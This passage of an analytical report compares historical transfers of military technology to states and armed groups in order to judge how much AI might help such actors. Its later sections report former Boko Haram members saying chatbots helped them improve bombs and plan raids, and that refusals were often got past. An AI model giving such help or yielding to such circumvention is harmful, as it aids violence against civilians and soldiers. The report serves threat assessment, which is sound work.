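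Biddle's main example is a tank battle on 26 February 1991. The Iraqis piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles made the vehicles visible from thousands of metres away and gave no real protection. The Iraqis' forward lookouts also failed to warn the main force. Nine American tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Biddle simulated the battle on a computer, changing one condition at a time.

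| Iraqi mistakes | American force | American vehicles lost, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | As in the real battle | 2 |
| No warning | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Poor positions | As in the real battle | about 2 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
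| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Full equipment, but a straggling advance | over 25 |

When the enemy made both mistakes, the Americans lost 40 vehicles without thermal sights and control of the air and 2 with them, so the equipment saved 38. When the enemy made neither mistake, the Americans lost almost 50 of their 68 vehicles even with the equipment, so it could not have saved more than about 20. A trial against a careless opponent would therefore have exaggerated the technology's value against a careful one.

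The fourth row is weaker evidence than it seems. Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) explains that the simulated Iraqis fought as well as American troops except for the mistakes he put in, so removing both mistakes gave Iraq an army of American quality. In reality, better digging and a few radio messages would not have done that.

The *Commentary* answers several critics. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle relied almost entirely on a simulation of a single battle, and he replied that the simulation takes up about eight of the article's 40 pages. Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough alone, and offered one battle as evidence for each. Biddle answered that Press's example for skill was an easier defensive fight. He said that in the other battle, which Press used to show technology winning without a skill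 advantage, the Iraqis were still poor shots, and the few hits they scored destroyed four of the best American tanks. He added that Press had explained why the coalition won easily, but the puzzle was why it lost so few people.

This argument matters for AI because it concerns whether a better tool can make up for a poor army. Press's view implies that it sometimes can, while Biddle's implies that it rarely can. Biddle suspected that Iraq would have done about as badly with American equipment. Exercises at the US Army's desert training centre support him, because a highly trained opposing force with simulated T-72s almost always beat units with the best American tanks. However, that force trained constantly on the same ground, which no real enemy would have done.

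Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, later argued that air power was neither sufficient nor necessary for the coalition's victory, and credited ground troops who were far better trained and equipped than Iraq's. Most participants in this debate therefore agree that Iraq's purchases did not make up for its weaknesses, but they disagree about which weakness was decisive.

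Biddle expected new technology to change little in wars between equally skilled armies. Outsiders often drew a different lesson from the Gulf War. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military studies mentioned the quality of personnel but concentrated on joint operations, in which the army, navy and air force follow a single plan.

### The Khan network's customers

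Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor in the early 1970s and took home designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He led the programme that gave Pakistan weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, about a decade after his return. He and a ring of businessmen also sold the technology abroad. Because the buyers got similar machines, comparing their results is unusually close to a controlled experiment.

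Iran bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts in 1987. In the mid-1990s it acquired parts for about 500 centrifuges and drawings of a more advanced type. In April 2006 it enriched uranium with 164 linked centrifuges, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000.

Libya bought more equipment, and more of it was ready to use. From 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. It also ordered 10,000 of the advanced type and obtained documents for a bomb design. When Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003, Libya had assembled only a few small test groups of centrifuges and had produced no enriched uranium.

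Iran had enough engineers and factories to learn to make centrifuge parts from drawings, so it could continue without its supplier. Libya had few engineers or factories and planned to buy even the workshop that would make its spares. North Korea, which received about two dozen centrifuges in the late 1990s, already had experienced weapons engineers. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall with some 2,000 centrifuges.

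Iran took nineteen years from its first purchase to its first successful linked group, but it suspended work for part of 2003 to 2005 under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany, so the learning took less time. Nobody can be sure that Libya would have failed with ten more years, because the United States and its partners seized a shipload of its parts in October 2003 and the programme ended soon afterwards. However, inspectors found centrifuges still in their crates, which suggests that Libya was a long way from success.

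Libya's experience shows a risk of buying complete packages. A buyer of finished goods can put off learning how they work, while a buyer with drawings and a few samples has to learn or give up. A state that rents a finished AI service might also put off learning how it works.

### Azerbaijan, 2020

Azerbaijan lost its first war with Armenia in 1994, and Armenian forces kept Nagorno-Karabakh and the surrounding districts. Azerbaijan then spent much of its oil income on its armed forces. It bought Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive onto a target, and in 2020 it bought Turkish Bayraktar TB2 armed drones. Turkish officers had been training its troops since the 1990s, and the two armies exercised together in the summer of 2020.

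When Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020, it flew old crop-dusting planes as decoys so that Armenian air defences would give away their positions, and then destroyed many of those defences with drones. Drones also found targets for the artillery and destroyed many tanks. In 44 days Azerbaijan recaptured much of the land it had lost, including the hilltop town of Shusha, and a ceasefire gave it the remaining districts around Nagorno-Karabakh.

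Azerbaijan's drones went into action within months of delivery, faster than any other equipment in these cases. The country could use them quickly because its organisation was already prepared and its supplier helped with planning as well as selling the drones. Armenia's air defences were mostly decades-old Soviet systems designed to hit larger and faster aircraft.

Observers still disagree about how much the drones contributed to the victory. Special forces took Shusha largely on foot, through wooded hills. About 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died, compared with about 3,800 on the Armenian side, which does not suggest that machines did most of the fighting. Armenia accused Turkey of taking a direct part in the war, which Turkey denied. If Turkish staff did much of the planning, the drones contributed less to the victory than they appear to have done, and Turkish help contributed more. The same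 model of drone also became much less effective in Ukraine in 2022, once Russia had organised its air defences.

### China's copied weapons

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that imitating foreign weapons no longer saves a state time or money, because weapons have become so much more complex. Scholars have often assumed that a rising state enjoys an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that it can use its rivals' research without repeating their mistakes. Gilli and Gilli argue that this was true when weapons were simpler. Imperial Germany, for example, soon built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906. China, however, struggled to produce fighters as good as America's, despite its vast industrial base and decades of trying to copy foreign weapons.

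They give two reasons. The first is that tiny errors can ruin a complex weapon. In War on the Rocks, they describe engineers testing for years to find flaws that are easy to miss but can disable an aircraft or expose it to enemy defences. The second is that the hardest work comes at the end. In The Washington Post, they report that engineers on America's F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost. On those figures, each unit of work in the final stage cost six times as much as before. Stolen data may still help greatly at that stage if it explains exactly how to make one troublesome material, so the value of espionage depends on how advanced the thief's own programme already is.

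In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, the Gillis concluded that China could not achieve military superiority by stealing technology. Their main example was jet engines. In 2019 China had not mastered the materials and machining that the most powerful engines require, where an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter.

The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) accepts that Soviet copying often failed but doubts that Chinese copying will. The Soviet Union was largely cut off from Western industry, whereas China makes parts for the world's technology companies, and its students and universities take part in research around the world. Its engineers can therefore learn much that stolen designs don't contain.

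Events since then support part of each argument. China now fits its own engines to fighters, including the J-20 stealth aircraft, so complexity did not stop it. But it began developing that family of engines in the 1980s and needed more than three decades, which does not suggest that copying saved it much time. China is also the most capable imitator in the world, and few dependent states could pay for thirty years of work to develop one component.

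### What the five cases share

| Transfer | Time taken | People who came with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet arms to Libya | Over a decade before the war | Up to 2,000 Soviet advisers | Routed by Chad |
| French training and missiles to Chad | About 3½ years | French trainers | Recaptured most of the north |
| Soviet and French arms to Iraq | Years, including a war with Iran | Foreign instructors | Expelled from Kuwait |
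| Centrifuges to Iran | 19 years, with interruptions | Few | Enriched uranium on a large scale |
| Centrifuges to Libya | 6 years, unfinished | Few | No enriched uranium |
| Drones to Azerbaijan | Months, after years of reform | Turkish officers | Regained most of the lost land |
| Copied jet engines in China | Over 30 years | Few; mainly its own engineers | Working engines |

The size of a purchase did not reliably predict its results. Libya bought more tanks than it could use and more centrifuges than it could assemble. Chad, Iran and Azerbaijan did better, and each had a specific task for the technology and an organisation already working on it. Libya also had many foreign instructors, so their presence did not guarantee success. Instructors helped most where the local army was free to act on what it learned.

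Operational capability also depended on the opponent. Chad attacked demoralised garrisons that had just lost their allies, and Azerbaijan faced air defences built for another kind of war. The same transfers would have produced smaller gains against better opponents. An assessor who compares a present-day state with Azerbaijan therefore also needs to compare that state's opponent with Armenia.

### What the record leaves out

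These cases are famous because their results were extreme, so they are not a fair sample. Failed transfers leave fewer traces, since a government that buys a system, cannot use it and puts it in storage has good reason to keep that secret. Inspectors know about Libya's unopened crates only because Gaddafi let them in.

States that expect to win are also more likely to start wars. Azerbaijan chose when to attack, and it might have waited if the exercises with Turkey had gone badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 states buy a new kind of weapon and five of them become much stronger as a result. Four of those five then go to war, as do three of the other fifteen. A historian who studied only the seven states that went to war would find that the weapon had made 57 per cent of them much stronger, compared with 25 per cent of all the buyers.

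Histories of war can also miss the benefits of transfers. A weapon that deters a rival from attacking may be a great success, but it will not appear in a list of battles. An armed force that improves steadily by a few per cent a year is just as easy to miss. These histories therefore overstate how often transfers produce dramatic results, good or bad, and contain little about modest gains. For most dependent states, an estimate of AI's effect has to capture modest gains.

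### Where software differs from tanks and centrifuges

Copying a model's file costs almost nothing and every copy is exact, so a state that downloads an open-weight model avoids the obstacle Gilli and Gilli describe, the difficulty of building a second machine as good as the first. A laboratory that trains a model on a stronger model's answers does something closer to reverse engineering, but the best open-weight models trail the leading commercial models by only months, whereas China took decades to develop its engines. The history of copied weapons is therefore a poor guide to how long a state must wait for a capable model, but a better guide to how long it will need to build that model into a missile or an air-defence network, where small faults can still ruin the whole system.

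A hosted model, which the developer runs and sells access to, improves without any work by the buyer. Libya's tanks grew older every year, whereas a ministry that subscribed to an AI service in 2025 may have a much better one in 2026 for the same fee. Its opponents get the improvement too if they subscribe. An update can also change behaviour that staff rely on, so they have to check the tool again. Users of open-weight models have to find and install better ones themselves.

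A supplier's leverage over a state that uses its AI model depends on how the state gets the model. As with Khan's drawings, nobody can take back an open-weight model after delivery. Software also needs no spare parts, so the supplier lacks the leverage that the CIA expected Moscow to gain over Libya, although the chips that run the model can fail and may be hard to replace. A state that uses a hosted model depends on its supplier more than Libya did. A Libyan tank could fight on for weeks without Soviet parts, but Anthropic's foreign customers immediately lost access to two models when the American government intervened in June 2026.

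The most useful question about these cases is how much of each delay came from hardware. Most of China's thirty years went into metals and machining, and much of Iran's nineteen went into making centrifuges that did not break. Those delays are almost no guide to software. Chad's trucks were ordinary vehicles, and most of its three and a half years went into training, reorganising and finding a method that worked. An army adopting AI would have to do the same kind of work, although a model that answers soldiers' questions might shorten the training.

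A state that already has a capable organisation and an experienced partner could reasonably expect to take a few months, as Azerbaijan did. A state that has to reorganise first will probably need several years. But Libya's quick change of tactics in 1987 suggests that even a badly run army can adopt a simple method in less than a year when it is losing and has just seen its enemy use that method.

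## Comparing with past adoption of new weapons by armed groups

Armed groups have less money than states and no arms industry, but many can change faster. Some have mastered a new weapon within weeks, while others have spent years and large sums of money and failed. The successes are much better known, so an assessor should start with a base rate, the share of all groups that adopted a new weapon or method when they had the chance. Researchers have calculated this rate for only a few methods, including suicide bombing.

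### How many groups took up suicide bombing

Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia movement, carried out its first suicide bombing in November 1982, and its attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut a year later made the method famous. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz found that 50 of 823 groups active between 1968 and July 2006, or 6 per cent, had used suicide bombing. Many of the others were obscure or short-lived, so he concentrated on the 233 groups that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had adopted the method, or 18 per cent. Among the remaining 590 groups, the share was 1.5 per cent.

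Suicide bombing is cheap, at a commonly quoted price of $150 a bomb, but hard for an organisation to adopt. A group has to recruit and train people who will die in the attacks, and its experts in other kinds of attack lose standing. The Provisional IRA, which judged its operations partly by whether its own members survived, never adopted it. The Colombian guerrilla movement FARC reportedly tried and failed. Fatah, the largest Palestinian faction, took almost two decades to adopt it, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008).

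In Horowitz's statistical model, a religious group in its first five years had a 50 to 60 per cent chance of adopting suicide bombing. The chance fell to 27 per cent at 15 years and 15 per cent at 22 years. Young non-religious groups had less than a 10 per cent chance. He thinks religion mattered mainly because it connected groups that could teach each other. Nearly every adopter had a link to an earlier one. In the mid-1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and willing members, yet Osama bin Laden sent people to Hezbollah to study the Beirut bombing. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

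The evidence for any single link between groups can be thin. In December 1992 Israel expelled 415 Palestinians, mostly Hamas members, to Lebanon, where Hezbollah apparently trained some of them. But Hamas carried out its first suicide bombing in April 1993, while most of those expelled were still in Lebanon, so imitation or other contacts probably played a part too. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, a secular movement, carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, almost as many as all the Middle Eastern groups combined.

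Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, corrected what they saw as flaws in Horowitz's research design and found that the case of suicide bombing no longer supported his theory. They put more weight on the need to overcome enemies with better technology. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* argues that a collectivist culture makes a group more likely to adopt the method. Horowitz also measures a group's age as the years from its founding to 2006, so the groups he counts as young were founded when suicide bombing was already well known. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a group's youth from the effect of the method being well known. Horowitz replies that even the early adopters tended to be young.

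### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had resources that most armed groups lack. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its assets at more than $1 billion. It recruited young scientists and engineers and bought good equipment openly. The fullest account of its weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row.

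The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo turned to mass killing after it spent millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 election and won almost no votes. Between 1990 and 1993 it tried several times to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, at targets that included the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases. There is no record of anyone falling ill. It then released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. These two attacks, about four years after the cult began its weapons work, killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

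*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) reports that Richard Danzig, like Ouagrham-Gormley, thinks biology depends on practice more than chemistry does. Aum Shinrikyo's leading biologist was a virologist with little experience of bacteria. The inner circle ran the programmes personally and exaggerated its progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. The police were slow to investigate, but even their occasional activity frightened the cult into shelving its work several times. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) also blames fantastical thinking and a capricious leadership for the cult's difficulties.

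Bleek argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult's biological programme had so many weaknesses that it would have failed even if one had been fixed. He worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, so his account is not fully independent of it. He also warns against taking much comfort from the failure, because the cult's incompetence contributed to it as much as the difficulty of the task did, and another group might be more competent. Aum kept trying after repeated failures, and this persistence helped it produce sarin.

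A modern AI model could have answered some questions that Aum's scientists could not, so Aum is weak evidence that a similar group would fail today for lack of knowledge. Its management problems are a better guide to how such a group would do, because a model would not have made Asahara's subordinates honest about their results or made him stick to one plan.

### Stinger missiles in Afghanistan

The Stinger is an American missile that one person can fire from the shoulder at a low-flying aircraft. In 1986 the United States began giving Stingers to the mujahideen, the Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army. Pakistan's intelligence service spent weeks training the gunners in camps in Pakistan. On 25 September 1986 a team shot down three helicopters near Jalalabad.

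This success relied on an established supply line, through which American and Saudi money had been reaching the guerrillas via Pakistan for more than six years. Some of the guerrillas had already used older shoulder-fired missiles with little success, so the Stinger was a better version of a familiar kind of weapon.

The Stinger's effect in Afghanistan is still in dispute. An American army estimate credited the Afghans with shooting down about 269 aircraft with 340 shots, a success rate of 79 per cent. But the estimate relied heavily on reports from the gunners, who received extra missiles if they were successful. According to Soviet figures, 98 aircraft and helicopters were lost to all causes in 1987 and 1988. Even if Stingers had caused every one of those losses, 340 shots would give a success rate of only 29 per cent. The Soviet figures may be too low, however, and may leave out Afghan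 government aircraft.

The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 1999 that the Stinger missile did not drive the Soviet army out of Afghanistan. Mikhail Gorbachev told the Soviet leadership on 13 November 1986, only seven weeks after the first Stinger kills, that the war should end within one or two years, and Kuperman traces his wish to leave to earlier concerns. Soviet pilots soon began to fly higher and more often at night, and to use flares to mislead the missiles. Defenders of the Stinger answer that forcing aircraft to fly higher helped the Afghan fighters, because the aircraft could then give Soviet ground troops less support. Both sides could be right, since a weapon can make fighters much safer from helicopters without deciding when the war ends.

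### Hezbollah in 2006

In July 2006 Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers, and Israel responded with 34 days of air strikes and ground attacks. Hezbollah had no air force and somewhere between 2,000 and 7,000 fighters in southern Lebanon. It killed 119 Israeli soldiers, lost an estimated 650 to 750 fighters, and was still firing rockets into Israel on the last day. *The 2006 Lebanon Campaign and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle and Friedman, 2008) describes how Hezbollah fought, based on interviews with 36 Israeli officers.

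Guided anti-tank missiles caused more than 50 of the 119 deaths, although most missed. Crews often fired a dozen at a time and hit with one or two, because Israeli vehicles dodged and hid behind smoke. Public estimates put the hit rate as low as 8 per cent and the share of hits that pierced the armour at 20 to 45 per cent. On those figures, 100 missiles would hit 8 times and pierce the armour two to four times, so someone who tested the missile alone would not have expected much from it.

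Hezbollah got more out of its weapons by preparing carefully. Israeli troops rarely found a firing position before it opened fire, even at close range. Some houses near the border had thicker walls on the side facing Israel. Fighters had weeks of food and ammunition in key villages, and they held their fire until larger formations came into range.

Hezbollah did other things badly. Its rifle fire was inaccurate, its counterattacks never involved more than a platoon (about 30 people), and its fighters seldom adjusted when the Israelis arrived from an unexpected direction. Biddle and Friedman still conclude that it inflicted more Israeli casualties per fighter than any Arab state army did in the wars of 1956, 1967, 1973 and 1982. That comparison needs caution because estimates of how many fighters Hezbollah had, and therefore of its casualty ratio, differ by a factor of 3.5, and because the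 Israeli army was out of practice at this kind of battle after years of policing the Palestinian territories.

Iran helped found Hezbollah and continued to arm and train it. Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000 gave the group six years to prepare the ground there before the 2006 war. Hezbollah was 24 years old by then, and Horowitz's model predicts that a group of that age is unlikely to adopt a radically new method. But he also argues that experienced groups are good at improving what they already do, and Hezbollah had been fighting Israeli soldiers in the same hills since the 1980s.

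### The Houthis' missiles and drones

The Houthis, a movement from Yemen's northern highlands, had fought the government with light weapons since 2004. In September 2014 they took the capital, Sanaa, and gained control of much of the army's ballistic missiles, along with soldiers who knew how to fire them. Nine months later, in June 2015, they and their allies in the army fired a Scud missile at Saudi Arabia. In November 2017 they fired a longer-range missile at Riyadh's airport, and in January 2022 their missiles and drones killed three people in Abu Dhabi. From late 2023 they attacked ships in the Red Sea often enough that many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa.

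United Nations investigators found that missiles the Houthis fired at Saudi Arabia were of Iranian origin, and that one of the group's drones was virtually identical to an Iranian model. The Houthis say they developed these weapons themselves, and Iran denies arming them. Most likely, Iran supplied designs, trainers and the most difficult parts, while the Houthis assembled many of the weapons and made the simpler ones themselves. Without Iran, they would probably have had little to replace the captured missiles with.

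A group may also claim a capability that belongs to its sponsor. The Houthis said they carried out the September 2019 attack that briefly halted about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The UN experts doubted that the Houthis had launched it, partly because the weapons could not have flown that far from Houthi territory. Anyone who believed the claim would have overestimated what the Houthis could do in 2019.

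### Drones from the shop

By 2014 the Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria, was using small consumer camera drones to film its attacks and scout targets. It bought drones and parts through a network of companies in several countries, including one in Britain, and later fitted the drones to drop small explosives in its own workshops. Documents found in Mosul include printed forms on which drone crews recorded their missions, so drone use had become routine by then.

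In October 2016 an explosive hidden in an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters. A few months later, the group's drones were dropping explosives on Iraqi troops in Mosul almost daily. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations forces, recalled that the group once flew 70 drones in 24 hours and nearly stopped the Iraqi advance. Use peaked in the spring of 2017 and then fell quickly. By then the Iraqis and their allies had jamming equipment, the leading manufacturer had blocked its drones from flying over parts of Iraq and Syria, and the group was losing the cities where it had its workshops. These changes came within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the decline. The group took two to three years to go from filming with drones to bombing with them regularly, and it kept its advantage for about half a year.

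Mexican cartels took up drones even faster. Kempkey and colleagues cite counts of 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Attacks rose about twentyfold in 2021, roughly doubled in 2022, and roughly doubled again in 2023 if the second half of the year was like the first. The counts include attacks of every size, and some of the early growth may come from officials paying more attention.

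In 2025, journalists reported that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly attack drones. Ukraine's counterintelligence service was investigating. Such training might make later attacks more skilful, but it cannot explain the jump in 2021 because Ukraine did not create the legion until 2022.

### What the successful groups had

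| Group and weapon | Teacher or sponsor | Place to practise | What it built on | Time to first results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin | None | Its own compounds | Recruits with chemistry training | About 4 years |
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological weapons | None | Its own compounds | Very little | Never |
| Mujahideen, Stingers | United States and Pakistan | Camps in Pakistan | Older missiles of the same kind | Weeks |
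| Hezbollah, anti-tank missiles | Iran | Southern Lebanon | Two decades of fighting Israel | 6 years of preparation before 2006 |
| Houthis, missiles and drones | Iran | Northern Yemen | Captured missiles and crews | 9 months, then years of improvement |
| Islamic State, drones | None known | Mosul and Raqqa | Camera drones and bomb workshops | 2 to 3 years |
| Cartels, drones | None established | Areas they controlled | Shop drones and explosives | About 1 year |

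Every group in the table had somewhere to practise, including Aum, whose biological programme failed completely. A safe place to practise is probably necessary for most weapons, but it is not enough. The successes and failures differ more clearly in whether the group had something to build on. The groups that already had a similar weapon, or at least trained people, got results, while Aum's biologists had to start almost from nothing.

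Outside training seems to matter most when a weapon was made for soldiers. The Afghans, Hezbollah and the Houthis all used military missiles, and a state supplied each of them with both hardware and training. The Islamic State and the cartels used drones without any known state training because a manufacturer had already made them simple enough for amateurs to fly. In this respect an AI model is closer to a camera drone than to a Stinger missile, since companies design it for people with no special training. The drone cases are therefore the best historical guide to how quickly an armed group might put AI to use, but they don't show whether AI could replace a sponsor like Iran, whose help also included engines, guidance parts and money.

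The drone and Stinger cases also show how fast an opponent can reduce a gain. Soviet pilots adapted to the Stinger within months, and the Islamic State lost most of its advantage in the air about as quickly. An assessor who assumed that either group's peak success rate would last would have overestimated the gain. Mexico is the exception so far, since cartel attacks were still rising three years after they began.

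### The groups missing from the record

Like the state transfers, these cases are famous for their results. A group that bought drones, crashed them and went back to rifles probably leaves even less trace than a government that never unpacked the weapons it received. The United States also gave Stingers to the UNITA rebels in Angola in 1986, but that transfer gets far less attention than the Afghan one.

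Research on suicide bombing has produced this kind of mistake. Horowitz notes that Robert Pape, who explained suicide bombing mainly by foreign occupation, had studied only the groups that used it. Many of those groups felt occupied, but so did many that never used it, including the IRA and the Basque group ETA. When Horowitz compared users with non-users, nationalist groups were no more likely than others to adopt suicide bombing. The table above has the same weakness, because it contains hardly any groups that had a sponsor, a refuge and a familiar weapon but still failed. Those three advantages can suggest which groups to watch, but using them to estimate a probability of success requires counting the failures too.

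Counting adopters too early leads to the opposite error of underestimating how far a method will spread. By the end of 1995, thirteen years after Hezbollah's first suicide bombing, only nine groups in Horowitz's list of dated adoptions had used the method. Another 31 adopted it in the next ten and a half years, 27 of them after 2001. Similarly, a small number of groups using AI seriously today would be weak evidence that the number will stay small.

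## Weighing reports of armed groups using AI

Direct evidence that some armed groups use AI comes mainly from former members who describe what their group did, AI companies that can read what their users typed, and police who search suspects' devices. Former members witnessed what happened but may misremember it. A company has the exact words of each request but cannot see what the user does with the answer. No one can observe how the same group would have done without AI, so these reports are usually better evidence that a group uses AI than of how much it gains.

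### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram, a jihadist movement, has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that, until recently, researchers studied such groups' use of AI mostly through traces in internet forums and Telegram channels, and mostly found propaganda. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher who has studied Boko Haram for almost a decade, instead conducted 57 in-person interviews with 27 former members for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (July 2026).

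HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives the fullest summary of her findings. Former ISWAP members described repeated in-person training by foreign jihadists between 2023 and 2025, including one session for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. According to *AI-Enhanced Terrorism Already Showing Up in Nigeria*, in US Africa Command's magazine ADF, the Islamic State sent instructors from Iraq, Afghanistan, North Africa and elsewhere. They brought laptops with encryption software, set up subscriptions and gave daily advice. JAS received its own training from other jihadist contacts.

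Both factions then set up AI units behind the front line. The units put questions to the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders, trained other commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the units' staff were trusted people from senior posts, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass questions up to a commander or the unit. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), leaders restricted access to keep oversight.

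Members named six products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They used them to identify and repair captured weapons, improve explosive devices, plan raids, review failed ones and keep their activities secret. Some requests met refusals, which trained users often got past. Members credited AI with several gains:

- A former JAS commander said that AI's advice had made the group's bombs more powerful.
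- A former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 people and lost 60. With AI's help, he said, it learned that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.
- An army trench had stopped ISWAP fighters on motorcycles. According to The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle*, they had seen motorcycles jump in a film, so they asked AI how to do it, modified their machines, practised, and later attacked successfully.

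The motorcycle story is the only one that includes losses. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in the training and eight made the jump. The model could supply steps, but the riders still had to learn the skill by practising. Few organisations would accept such losses, so another group with the same advice might not get the same result.

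Some former members also said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found only conventional uses. Being open to such weapons is weak evidence that a group plans to use them, and even weaker evidence that it could. Kempkey and colleagues add that groups with close ties to local people have a reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, because they depend on those people for recruits and supplies.

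### How much the interviews can establish

Juelich does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. She relied on people's recollections and had no platform records, so nobody outside the companies can check what the fighters asked or what the models answered.

Most of the members were recalling events from between about half a year and three years earlier. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, which is when the members were using the tools, so a reader relying on the journal's dates would think they were describing current events. The findings therefore concern old models. Newer ones are more capable and often have stronger safeguards, and Juelich did not test whether the group's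 methods would still work.

ADF describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who were more likely than ordinary fighters to have dealt with AI. Some may have exaggerated to seem important, and others may have blamed AI for their own choices. Members of two hostile factions, trained through separate networks, told similar stories, which makes the accounts more credible, although the same researcher interviewed both.

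A Google spokesman disputed part of the account, saying that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the answers neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse. The commander who praised AI's help with bombs could still be right, since an experienced bomb-maker can find a general answer useful. *ИИ учи терористи как да бъдат по-добри*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not say whether they had found and closed the accounts. Outside experts could settle much of this dispute if they had the original exchanges.

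Each claimed gain also has other possible causes. The bombs may have improved because the group had more practice or better materials. The advice to send fewer fighters is ordinary guerrilla tactics, which an experienced commander could have given, and the anecdote includes no figures for losses or success rates in the smaller raids. Juelich told AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the internet and battle-hardened commanders had long helped jihadists, but that step-by-step instruction and the chance to ask specific questions were new. These new features are a good reason to expect some gain, but they do not show how large it was.

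Attack records cannot show how much AI helped ISWAP. Samuel (2025), in *Unseen advances, quiet offensives*, found that the group overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* cites a rise in ISWAP attacks from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025. Both findings are consistent with AI having helped. But ISWAP began using AI in 2023, so the low figure for 2024 is hard to explain unless the group needed a year or more to learn. Better spying could also explain the increase, since the Institute for Security Studies' *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* reports that spying generally precedes attacks by Boko Haram's factions.

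### Units and training as evidence

Reports of dedicated units and training are stronger evidence than reports of bigger explosions. A fighter is more likely to be right about whether he spent days in a room with a projector and a foreign trainer than about why a bomb was more powerful. Dozens of people attended the training, so other defectors can confirm or deny his account.

Boko Haram's factions spent money on subscriptions and assigned some of their most valuable specialists to these units, which suggests that their leaders expected to benefit. A unit can also keep working when one skilled member dies or defects. The units are therefore evidence that Boko Haram has some of the organisational capital that AI requires.

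The leaders' belief in AI is not evidence that it helped them, though. Aum Shinrikyo spent years and large sums on biological weapons that never worked. Setting up an AI unit may also have been a small step for Boko Haram. Both factions already had specialised internal units, including a police service with agents in civilian communities, so they could add another without changing how they fought. Restricting access to a few trained people presumably also slowed the use of AI, because other fighters had to wait for one of them to ask their questions.

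Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the network shares technical skills between its provinces. The inference is reasonable, but she has no interviews from those affiliates. An assessor judging a group in Somalia or Afghanistan should treat the inference as a reason to look for trainers and laptops there.

### The weapons cell in northern Yemen

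In September 2026 Anthropic described a group of users in northern Yemen who had three guided weapons programmes: a rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Unlike Juelich, Anthropic had the users' requests and Claude's answers.

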